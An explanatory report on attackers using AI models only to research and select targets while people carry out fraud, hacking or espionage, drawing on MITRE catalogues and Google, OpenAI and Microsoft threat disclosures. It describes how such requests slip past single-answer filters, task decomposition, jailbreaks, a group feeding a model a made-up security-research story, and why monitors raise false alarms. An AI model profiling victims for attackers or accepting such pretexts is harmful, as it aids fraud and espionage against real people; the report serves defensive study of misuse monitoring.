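# AI used only for reconnaissance in attacks carried out by people

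## What does it mean for AI to do only the reconnaissance?

In reconnaissance-only use of AI, an AI system helps prepare for fraud, hacking or an influence operation (a covert, coordinated attempt to sway opinion), but people carry it out. The system finds possible victims, gathers background on them or helps someone practise. People later commit the theft, break in or publish the deceptive material, often over channels that the company running the AI cannot see.

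Suppose a man wants to steal from a mid-sized building firm. He asks a chatbot who runs the firm's finance department, and it finds the name on the firm's own website. He then asks what a finance director in that trade usually approves, and gets a sensible answer. He closes the chat, phones the finance director, poses as a supplier and talks her into paying him. The chatbot wrote nothing that she saw or heard. His two questions were dual-use requests, meaning that they serve legitimate and malicious purposes equally well. A salesman or a job applicant might have asked them for honest reasons.

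### Attacks have stages

Treating the two questions and the telephone call as parts of one attack is an old habit among defenders. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, gave the habit its best-known form while working at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and redrew it for break-ins to computer networks. Their version has seven links:

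1. Reconnaissance: researching, identifying and selecting targets.
2. Weaponization: packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or because a person opened it.
5. Installation: a backdoor goes onto the victim's machine.
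6. Command and control: the intruder steers the machine from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: usually the theft of data.

The intruder has to get through every link, so a defender who breaks any one of them stops the attack. In principle that includes reconnaissance, but the target has little to work with at that point. When Hutchins and colleagues matched defensive measures to each link, they had two for reconnaissance: analytics on the target's website, to notice someone looking around, and firewall rules, to shut that person out. Both depend on the attacker visiting the target's own machines. The man in the invented case used a chatbot instead, so the building firm's web server logged at most a visit from the chatbot's search tool.

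MITRE ATT&CK covers the same ground in more detail. The US non-profit MITRE maintains this public catalogue of attacker behaviour, which is sorted into tactics (why an attacker takes a step) and techniques (how). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates the current version, 20, to 13 October 2026, and a small revision, 20.1, has followed. The catalogue's main part, on company networks, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques. Studies from before spring 2026 use 14 tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion in two in its April release.

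The first two of the 15 tactics in MITRE's list are Reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information for planning, and Resource Development, in which the attacker sets up accounts, tools and other resources. The attacker doesn't try to get into the network until the third, Initial Access. One reconnaissance technique, which MITRE calls "Identify Roles", is finding out who the key people in an organisation are and what they have access to. The question about the finance department is a clear example of this technique.

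In March 2026 MITRE added an entry to the catalogue, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), for attackers who use public AI services to collect and analyse openly available information about people and organisations they may target. One of its two examples is APT42, an Iranian espionage group that used language models to look for official email addresses for its target lists and to research potential business partners. Preventive controls do not easily stop the technique because it happens outside the target's control, and MITRE advises defenders to concentrate on related later stages such as Initial Access.

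ATT&CK is about networks, and the man in the invented case never touched one. MITRE has had a separate catalogue for fraud since April 2026. The catalogue, described in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026), takes reconnaissance from ATT&CK and widens it to include planning for fraud. It also adds two tactics that network intrusions lack, positioning (the preparations a fraudster makes once inside) and monetization (turning the takings into usable money). One of its design rules is that an institution must be able to see a technique's effects during the incident. Research in a chat window fits that rule badly, because a bank sees the payment but can't connect it with a question someone asked a week earlier.

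*Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, by the research group Debunk.org, describes a framework for influence operations that is modelled on ATT&CK and has four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess.

In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), the same Hutchins mentioned earlier, tried to put all three fields on a single chain of ten links. Reconnaissance is not the first link because, they argue, an operation that wants to study people on social media most likely needs an internet address, an email address or phone number, and some accounts first, and will probably have disguised them. The argument also applies to chatbots, since someone who does research through a commercial AI service usually needs an account there, and the account leaves its own traces whatever they ask.

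### The terms

Reconnaissance is gathering information about possible targets before an attack. Targeting is using that information to choose whom or what to attack and how. Hutchins and colleagues put both in the first link of their kill chain, whereas MITRE describes reconnaissance as gathering information that supports targeting. MITRE's distinction is more useful for AI because a model may do one and not the other. For example, compiling a list of forty finance directors is reconnaissance, while picking the one most likely to pay a stranger is targeting. A request for the second is much harder to mistake for sales research.

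Rehearsal is practising or testing a step before using it on a real target. The man would have been rehearsing if he had asked the chatbot to play a sceptical accountant while he tried out his story. None of ATT&CK's 15 tactics is called rehearsal, so it may well appear under a different tactic in reports that sort cases that way.

The harmful act is the step that injures the victim, here the telephone call that gets the money sent. Some definitions of harm are broader. Nimmo and Hutchins include any behaviour that "actually or potentially" puts people at physical risk, defrauds them or compromises their personal information, among other things. Under that definition, a file on a dissident's movements could be harmful before anyone acts on it. The broad definition has some merit, especially when the target is a private person. But it removes the distinction between a model looking somebody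 up and a person robbing them, and the idea of reconnaissance-only use depends on that distinction.

Reconnaissance also ends when the attack begins. Intruders already inside a network use AI to make sense of unfamiliar systems or to summarise stolen files. This work comes after the break-in, so it isn't reconnaissance, even though it resembles research and Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) likens the model in this role to an on-demand research assistant. ATT&CK has separate tactics for it, such as Discovery and Collection.

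### Three degrees of involvement

In reconnaissance-only use, AI only helps prepare an attack. A person reads what the model wrote and acts on it, and none of the text reaches the victim. AI can be more deeply involved in two ways. It can produce material that the attacker uses on the victim, such as a phishing email, a forged document or malware. It can also carry out the attack, operating tools and taking the steps itself while people set the goal. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign of this last kind. The paper was written at Anthropic, whose model the attackers used.

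A rough test is to ask what reached the victim. If only a person's own words and actions reached the victim, the AI helped prepare the attack. If the model's output reached the victim, the AI produced material for the attack. If the model itself acted on the victim's systems or wrote to the victim unprompted, it carried out at least part of the attack.

The test works at the extremes but is less reliable at the boundary between preparation and material used in the attack. If the chatbot had drafted notes for the telephone call and the man had read them aloud, the finance director would have heard the model's sentences. Whether the notes count as preparation depends on how much he changed them, and nobody outside the call would know that.

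The same problem arises in a documented operation. Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities. According to Microsoft, they use AI to read job advertisements and extract the skills an employer wants, which is reconnaissance by any definition. They also use AI to supply names that fit a given nationality. Microsoft classifies this as reconnaissance too, although the name goes on the application and the employer reads it. The group then uses AI on the photographs and identity documents it submits, which is clearly no longer reconnaissance because this material is used on the victim.

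MITRE's categories do not settle the matter either, because they are organized by the order of events rather than by what reaches the victim. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) separates researching a target with AI from generating content, and both from writing malicious code, but it also treats content as something attackers may make before an operation begins. Its sub-entry on written content cites a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Anthropic's coding tool produce forged tax certificates, which are plainly attack material. ATT&CK's Reconnaissance tactic includes "Phishing for Information", which means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal things. An AI-written message of that kind therefore counts as reconnaissance under ATT&CK, even though it reaches the victim as a lure.

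Published figures on AI and attack "preparation" don't isolate reconnaissance-only use, so a reader who takes "preparation" to mean research will overestimate how common that use is. Guru and colleagues distinguish actors who use AI to prepare from actors who use it inside a live network. They count malware development as preparation, and 560 of the 832 accounts in their data had used the model for it. Microsoft's division between AI as an accelerator and AI as a weapon doesn't isolate reconnaissance either, because it groups drafting lures and debugging malware with the uses in which people "retain control over objectives, targeting, and deployment decisions".

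Real cases usually mix these degrees. Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that most malicious use of AI it had observed centred on producing text, code or media, which is closer to producing material than to reconnaissance. Attackers can also use more than one supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors (the people or groups behind attacks) typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different points in their work. "Only reconnaissance" may therefore describe the whole operation, as with the man and his telephone, or only the part that one AI company saw, while a competitor's model wrote the lure. The first company's records would look the same in both cases.

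### The layers of protection

AI companies use several layers of safeguards against misuse. In the innermost layer, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware.

Filters are software, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those that break the rules. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic runs such checks in real time on its most capable models to stop things like ransomware development. It sends riskier dual-use security work through a programme that lets verified defenders carry on. Refusals and filters are output-level safeguards, meaning that they judge one request and its answer by their content.

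Account review, or usage monitoring, focuses on the customer. Software flags suspicious use, investigators read further, and the company can close the account. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts this way, a figure that includes only those it had enough detail on to analyse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes banning a user's other accounts and trying to detect new ones, with a right of appeal, and referring some cases to the police.

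### The first disclosures

Public reports of hackers using AI have included research on targets from the start. On 14 February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reported that five state-linked hacking groups had been using OpenAI's models. The table combines OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) with the longer account in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024).

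| Group | Link | Research | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Companies, security tools, vulnerabilities | Scripts, debugging, likely phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Intelligence agencies, notable people, other hacking groups | Translation, coding help, ways to hide processes |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Ways for malware to avoid detection | App and web code, likely phishing content |
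| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Think tanks and experts, known vulnerabilities | Basic scripts, likely phishing content |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Satellite communications, radar imaging | Scripts |

Microsoft introduced a label for the research, "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (an LLM is a large language model), and applied it to every group except Crimson Sandstorm. The label is loose, since Forest Blizzard's questions about radar concerned a technology, not a victim. Emerald Sleet is the clear case of looking for people to attack. It was already sending deceptive emails to specialists on North Korea, and it used the models to identify more of them. It also had the models draft content that was probably meant for such emails, so even this early example goes beyond reconnaissance. MITRE's second example of querying AI services, a group called Kimsuky, is almost certainly the same case,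 since Microsoft says the two names overlap and the descriptions nearly match.

OpenAI said that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave attackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond what ordinary tools already offered, and Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored. Both companies were judging the models of early 2024, and today's models are far stronger.

Salmon Typhoon's case shows how the different safeguards applied to one user. The group retrieved public information about intelligence agencies, which Microsoft compared to using a search engine. When it asked for potentially malicious code, the model declined. The companies later shut down its accounts, along with those of the other four groups. According to Microsoft, the investigation began with who the users were, because its analysts had already linked the groups' infrastructure to known hackers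 and shared that information with OpenAI.

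## Why do safeguards that judge single answers miss it?

The model had enough reason to decline Salmon Typhoon's request for malicious code, because such code would be dangerous no matter who had it. It had no such reason to decline the group's research questions or the two questions from the man who phoned the finance director. A safeguard that judges single answers would therefore have had no grounds to block the answers to his questions.

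The argument behind this has four premises:

1. A filter works only on text, namely the request and the answer.
2. The same text serves a recruiter, a journalist and a fraudster.
3. What makes the fraudster's request harmful is his intention and what he does later.
4. Neither of these is in the text.

If all four hold, a filter has to treat the three people alike, so it can't block the fraudster without also blocking the recruiter and the journalist.

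*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes much the same argument about phishing. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The argument is easier to make for reconnaissance in one respect, because a phishing email at least reaches the victim, while the name of a finance director goes no further than the attacker's notes.

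### How well do the premises hold?

A filter may check a single message, while the model itself may have a long conversation and notes from earlier ones to go on. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), which revises its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says it wants models to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. The revision includes a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This would help with a user who had asked last week how to imitate a supplier's invoice, but not with someone who asks only two ordinary questions and leaves.

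The easiest way to check the claim that one text serves many people is an exercise from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, so that its answer works more like a policy than a single decision. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

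If 1,000 people ask a model who runs a building firm's finance department, most are presumably selling something, looking for work or chasing an invoice. The firm publishes the answer on its own website, so it is hard to think of a sensible policy that would have the model refuse. It is much less certain that most people have honest reasons for sending targeting requests, such as asking which finance director is most likely to pay a stranger, though some would use the answer to train staff to spot fraud.

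The premise that harm lies only in the intention and the later act has exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. In reconnaissance, the nearest equivalent is sensitive information about private people, such as a home address. OpenAI, describing the 2025 version of its Model Spec, listed detailed instructions for violating personal privacy alongside bomb-making as things a model should never provide. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists sensitive personal data among that version's restricted content. A filter can apply such a rule without any information about the person asking.

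The exception protects private people better than it protects companies. Firms publish job titles and business email addresses so that strangers can use them, and the man in the invented case needed nothing else. Even for home addresses, the rule doesn't identify bad actors. A lost relative may want an address as much as a stalker does, but the developer has decided that stopping the stalker matters more than helping the relative. Narayanan and Kapoor came to a similar view of sexual images of adults. A model can't determine whether the person shown has consented, so developers who want to stop the abuse refuse all such images. They think refusing legitimate requests is justified for these images but hard to justify for emails.

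People sometimes reveal their intention in what they ask. In an example from Anthropic, asking how to whittle a knife is fine unless the user says he wants to kill his sister with it. Google has reported that some of the reconnaissance it observed triggered safety responses.

But people can easily evade a safeguard that depends on what they admit. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, though only the opening words differed. The researchers, most of them at the security firm Irregular, consider this a defect because nobody can reliably tell what a user intends from the request alone. Anthropic concedes that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves.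 It adds that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows, which is reasonable as ethics but does not help the finance director.

Models are also inconsistent when a request makes the user's intention clear. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. A model passed a task only if its answers to all three versions were safe. Every model did worse on this measure than its average safety score suggested. One of the two weakest of the seven areas was privacy and data misuse, which is the closest to reconnaissance because it covers collecting information on people, tracking them and identifying them. Rewording an ambiguous request without changing its meaning could also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

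The prompts were synthetic and another model did the grading, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. The test is also easier for safeguards than real reconnaissance would be, because the malicious versions of the prompts signal their purpose, which a fraudster has no reason to do.

The later act has no comparable exceptions. When the filter runs, the man hasn't made his telephone call yet.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

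If intention is hard to read, a developer might ignore it and judge only the model's answer. OpenAI moved in this direction with *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes training models on the safety of their answers. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the intention a request implied, which made them brittle on dual-use requests. With the newer approach, a model can answer a biology question in general terms and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

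This works when the details are what make an answer dangerous. The answer to the man's first question is a name, which has no dangerous details to leave out.

Linder and colleagues also want to judge content, and they set out five properties on which to judge a cybersecurity request: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. Their framework isn't meant for questions about finance departments, but if it were applied to one, nearly every property would count in favour of answering. The answer carries out almost none of the attack, contains no expertise, and is something that honest people ask for all the time.

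The exception is the fourth property, since the answer doesn't help anyone defend a network. The strictest sample policy that Linder and colleagues sketch allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate benefit to defenders. That policy would stop both the man and the job applicant, for the same reason.

Linder and colleagues write that early stages of an attack may look benign, and that a request matching a technique in MITRE's catalogue does not show that the user is malicious. They consider judging single requests necessary but insufficient, and want developers to add controls that assess several requests together.

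### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even if somebody built a good filter for detecting traces of bad intent, most of its alarms would be false when the base rate (the share of all requests or accounts that are malicious) is low.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
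| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, which is 0.94%. An investigator would go through about 106 flagged requests to find one attacker.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p)), where p is the base rate, c the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. Raising c hardly helps, since even if the filter caught all 100 malicious requests, only 0.99% of its alarms would be right. Lowering f helps much more, but it would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 before even half the alarms were right.

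The result also depends heavily on p, which is invented here. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, uses 8% as a realistic rate. At that rate, 89% of the filter's flags would be correct, and the problem would largely go away. The 0.94% is therefore not an estimate of how any company's filter performs.

Detectors in neighbouring fields have the same problem. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested four detectors of phishing websites, and all four became less precise as the share of phishing sites was lowered from 46% towards 0.05%, even though they were examining the harmful sites themselves. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that an outsider has taken over. When 2% of the runs were attacks, one detector with a respectable score on the usual test raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one.

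In that study, the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of the "hard negatives", the harmless runs that are easy to confuse with attacks. In reconnaissance, the recruiter's question is an extreme case of a hard negative, because it may match the fraudster's word for word.

The illustrative filter is therefore far too optimistic. If the malicious and harmless requests are identical, the filter has to flag them at the same rate, so c equals f. The formula then reduces to p, which means the share of alarms that are right is the base rate. A filter that flagged 1% of all requests would catch one of the 100 malicious requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones, which is no better than picking requests at random. On real requests, a filter would perform somewhere between this and the 95% filter, and closer to random the more an attacker keeps to ordinary questions.

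### Why not refuse everything?

A company could stop trying to tell fraudsters from harmless users and have its model refuse any question about who does what in an organisation. With the invented base rate, 9,999 of every 10,000 people it refused would be harmless. The fraudster would look at the firm's website instead, and the model can't save him much time in finding a single published name.

Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because it withholds information from people who need it and fails customers with legitimate work to do. Those people include a firm's own security staff, who may ask the same question as an attacker to find out what an outsider could learn about the firm's finance department. Claude should also consider whether the information is freely available when deciding how much weight to give a possible harm.

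A softer version is to check people's identities and give more help to those who pass. Linder and colleagues suggest this for cybersecurity, where it is plausible because comparatively few people need a model to probe a network for weaknesses. But almost anyone may have reason to look up a company, so identity checks for that would mean checking most of the public. The man could also pass one under his own name, since he hasn't yet done anything wrong.

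None of this justifies removing refusals and filters. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that would rule out safeguards either in the model or around it. He is right where reconnaissance is concerned. Refusing to give out home addresses, or to pick the most gullible name from a list, inconveniences honest users fairly little and makes an attacker's work somewhat harder. A refusal is worth having when the possible harm is severe or when few honest people would send the request, but most reconnaissance on companies meets neither condition.

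### Jailbreaks and divided tasks

Jailbreaking is one of two better-known ways around safeguards that resemble this one but have different remedies. In a jailbreak, the user tricks a model into giving an answer that its developer has forbidden. The answer contains the forbidden material, so a good enough filter could recognise it, and each improvement to the filter makes jailbreaks harder. Narayanan and Kapoor call such evasions potentially fixable for this reason, and contrast them with misuse that never breaks the model's rules. The man with his two questions broke no rule, so enforcing the rules more strictly would not affect him.

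Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it formally as a series of requests q₁ to qₖ from a user with a harmful goal h, where no single request achieves h but all of them together do. A filter that judges the requests one at a time therefore has little to flag, while a reviewer with the complete record has, in principle, enough information to recognise h. In the paper's main example, an AI agent writes a phishing email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back and passes them to the attacker, all within one record.

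The building firm's case doesn't fit the definition, because the man's two requests together give him only a name and a rough idea of what that person approves. The theft also needs the telephone call, which never becomes a request to the model. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if it raises the alarm within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the goal. In reconnaissance-only use, the model may never commit to anything harmful, and a person carries out the goal somewhere else. The record then has no harm window, so a monitor could read all of it without finding a point where it should have stepped in.

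In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for looking beyond single prompts. They argue that most safety tests check whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, whereas real misuse often spreads over many requests and sessions. They write of "the impossibility of misuse detection at the level of individual prompts". That is too strong as a general statement, because some people reveal their intent in the prompt, but it is about right for those who don't. In their tests, filters had more trouble recognising the pieces of a divided task than recognising jailbreaks, which supports the weaker claim.

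One example is a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which left one person dead and seven injured. The attacker had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he did not ask outright how to build a bomb. Another example is a false-identity job scheme like Jasper Sleet's, in which applicants had models draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Any one of those requests could have come from an honest applicant, and OpenAI saw the fraud only when it compared the activity of many users.

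Brown and colleagues therefore recommend stateful monitoring, which combines evidence of how people use a model across requests, sessions or accounts. A provider tracks what each user has asked and acts once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Their version assumes that the provider can trace requests to one user, and it works best when the provider receives the harmful task in pieces.

The job applicants come close to meeting that second condition, because the models wrote much of what the employers received. The Las Vegas attacker is a more doubtful case, since he assembled and drove the bomb himself and his questions together didn't amount to a plan for doing so. The man with the telephone doesn't meet it at all, because even his complete history would show the provider only two questions about finance departments.

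## What do cases from hacking and espionage show?

Someone would have to see both the chat and the telephone call to connect the man's two questions with the theft. In hacking, a company can sometimes see both the chat and the attack, because attacks often arrive by email or over a network that a company monitors. Google is unusually well placed to make this connection because it runs the AI model Gemini and one of the largest email services, and owns Mandiant, whose staff investigate break-ins at other organisations.

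The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, researchers saw "direct and indirect links" between attackers' use of Gemini and their operations. Four of the groups it describes had used Gemini to research people or organisations.

| Group | Link | What it wanted from Gemini | What Google saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
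| UNC6418 | Unknown | Email addresses and login details | Phishing of all the same accounts |
| Temp.HEX | China | Details on individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations | A campaign that included similar targets in Pakistan |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Facts about security and defence firms, technical jobs and salaries | No particular attack reported |
| APT42 | Iran | Official email addresses, possible business partners, a persona to suit a target | No particular attack reported |

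Google labels activity in the early stages of investigation "UNC", short for "uncategorized" (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). Google disabled the assets, presumably accounts, that it associated with each of the four groups' activity.

### The same accounts

The closest match between research and attack comes from UNC6418, a group that Google hasn't tied to any country. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and the login details of sensitive accounts. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it target all of these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

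How much this proves depends on the number of accounts. Google hasn't published the real figures, but suppose the group had asked about ten accounts, and its campaign reached one in five of all the accounts that such a group might want. If the research and the campaign were unrelated, the chance of the campaign reaching all ten would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With only two accounts, it would be one in 25. The phrase "all these accounts" suggests there were more than two, and coincidence would be a poor explanation even for two.

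A better rival explanation is that the group had already chosen its targets. An operator with a list of officials might ask Gemini to fill in the missing addresses, then phish everyone on the list, including the people for whom Gemini had found nothing. Google writes that the group was seeking the addresses and login details, but doesn't say that Gemini supplied any. Gemini probably didn't supply many working passwords, since an attacker who has somebody's password has less need to phish for it.

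The match is therefore good evidence that the same people did the research and then the phishing, but much weaker evidence that Gemini's answers helped them.

On Google's account, UNC6418 is also the clearest case of reconnaissance-only use among the four, because the group used Gemini to look things up and then attacked by email. But Google doesn't say who wrote the emails, and the group could have used another company's model to write them.

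The case is a weaker example of requests that a filter has no grounds to refuse. A journalist or a supplier may well want the email address of someone in the defence sector, but hardly anyone except security staff checking for leaks has an honest reason to ask a chatbot for other people's login details. A model could therefore refuse the request for login details without knowing who was asking.

### Similar targets

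Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on particular people, including targets in Pakistan. It also collected data on how separatist organisations in various countries are structured and operate. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not see Temp.HEX directly target anyone as a result, but soon afterwards Temp.HEX included "similar targets in Pakistan" in its campaign.

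This is a much looser link than the one for UNC6418. Google doesn't explain what made the targets similar, and they might have shared an employer or only a nationality. A China-based group that researches people in Pakistan is presumably already interested in the country, and would quite likely attack somebody there whether or not it had used AI.

Finding "similar" targets in a campaign is only weak evidence that research by AI fed into it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the group would include such targets in 80 out of 100 campaigns without the research, and in 95 out of 100 with it. Seeing them then multiplies the odds that the research fed into the campaign by 95/80, or about 1.2. For UNC6418, a match on just two accounts would multiply the odds against coincidence by about 25.

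The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, a news story about the February findings, quotes Google as admitting that the group "included similar targets in Pakistan in their campaign". It omits the first half of the sentence, where Google said it had seen no direct targeting as a result of the research. A reader could easily conclude that the group attacked the people it had looked up.

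Google's later reports also make it doubtful that Temp.HEX used AI only for research. Google renamed the group Basin Castle in July 2026, and it appears under that name in the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the group used models to profile high-value targets at an early stage, draft and translate lures, write disguised malware, and fix commands for use after a break-in.

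In February, Temp.HEX appeared to use AI only for research and to carry out its attacks by hand. By September, it was using AI in nearly every part of its work. The group may have found new uses for AI in the meantime, or Google may have seen only part of its activity the first time.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* makes the second explanation plausible. It describes a China-linked cluster of activity that overlaps notably with Temp.HEX and has mostly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. The operators used software that pools accounts for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If they spread their work across all three companies' models, Google may have seen little besides the research.

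The new names can also lead to double counting. APT42 is now Calanque Ion, and SecurityWeek's September description of it (finding target email addresses, researching from public sources, translating) closely resembles Google's February description of APT42. A reader who added up the groups in the two editions without the table of names would count two groups as four.

### Ordinary research by known hackers

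UNC2970 is a North Korean government-backed group that focuses on the defence sector and poses as corporate recruiters. It used Gemini to compile public information and profile high-value targets, which included researching major cybersecurity and defence companies and mapping specific technical jobs and their salaries.

Google Threat Intelligence Group says this activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". If anything, that is an understatement, because a real recruiter also has to know which firms employ the right engineers, what the jobs are called and what salary would tempt someone to move. The North Koreans needed the same facts to pose as recruiters, and the better they pretended, the more their questions would resemble a real recruiter's.

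Google names no attack that followed from this research. It calls the research malicious because of who was doing it, so that judgment depends on whether Google identified the group correctly. If it did, the inference is fair, since hackers who pose as recruiters have an obvious use for salary figures. There is still some doubt about the purpose, because North Korea's fake job applicants, such as those Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, would also want to know about technical jobs and salaries, and they commit a different kind of harm.

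APT42, the Iranian group in MITRE's entry on public AI services, only partly fits the pattern of using AI just for reconnaissance. Its searches for email addresses and business partners were reconnaissance, meant to find a believable reason for getting in touch.

But APT42 also gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. This is targeting, but the victim then receives messages from the persona, such as an invented journalist or investor, so it is a borderline case like the notes for a telephone call. The group also used Gemini to translate text into and out of local languages and to help develop malware and other attack tools, and these uses are much further from research.

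The Record reports that APT42 has previously imitated media brands and sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors. This history makes it likely that the group meant to use the personas, but it doesn't show that the group used any particular one.

APT31, a China-based group that was looking for technical weaknesses, told Gemini a made-up story about doing security research and had it analyse the results of security tests against specific targets in the United States. Google writes that such activity blurs the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance.

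The resemblance to honest work is weaker here than with UNC2970. Companies hire people to test their defences, but a tester needs the company's permission, and a provider could request evidence of it, directly or through its model. No one needs permission to look up salaries. The target also has some chance of noticing security tests, which may leave traces on its machines, but no chance of noticing research that stays in a chat window.

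John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Record that it is hard to compare how countries use Gemini. He said that North Korea and Iran were early to use AI to deceive people, while Chinese groups are developing a variety of uses for AI agents.

### Company hierarchies and one computer

The closest match in Google's reports to the invented case of the building firm is in the May edition. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask models for detailed hierarchies of particular departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for information about the companies' relationships with outside firms. In an appendix, Google classifies the questions about hierarchies under MITRE's "Identify Roles" technique.

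According to Google, the information lets attackers write more convincing phishing emails to people who have administrative access or handle sensitive data. This is a reasonable explanation of how the information could be used, but Google doesn't name the attackers or the companies, or describe any email sent as a result. It also doesn't say how it knew that the people asking were attackers, which is the most important fact to establish when the requests are this ordinary.

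Google describes an attacker who tried to use an AI model to find out the exact make and model of a computer that a high-value target used. The attacker also asked for photographs of the person using it. Google doesn't report that the AI found the answer.

This request stands out more than a question about a finance department, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since fans and technology writers also want to know which laptop a famous person uses. Google says that this level of detail often comes before an attack designed for one specific device, but doesn't claim that anyone attacked this person.

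These two cases therefore have the weakest evidence of a link to an attack of any of Google's cases, although one of them is the closest match to the pattern this report covers. A case that consists only of ordinary questions will always be hard to document.

### Silver Lining Playbook

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an espionage case it calls "Silver Lining Playbook". OpenAI banned a small set of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China and had been gathering information about people and government offices in the United States. The case shows both the research and the intended approach, but the attack may never have taken place.

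The evidence for a Chinese origin is circumstantial but consistent. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, and hid their location. They drafted emails posing as employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company, but wrote in the simplified characters typical of the mainland rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong.

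Some of what they asked for was reconnaissance:

- where federal government offices are, and which states have the most federal agencies and officials;
- how federal staff are distributed among the states;
- past interviews and interests of particular Americans, among them hosts at the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America;
- which online forums and websites American professionals and job seekers in economics and finance use.

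ChatGPT answered using public sources. A student of American government could have asked for the first two items, and a job seeker could have asked for the last.

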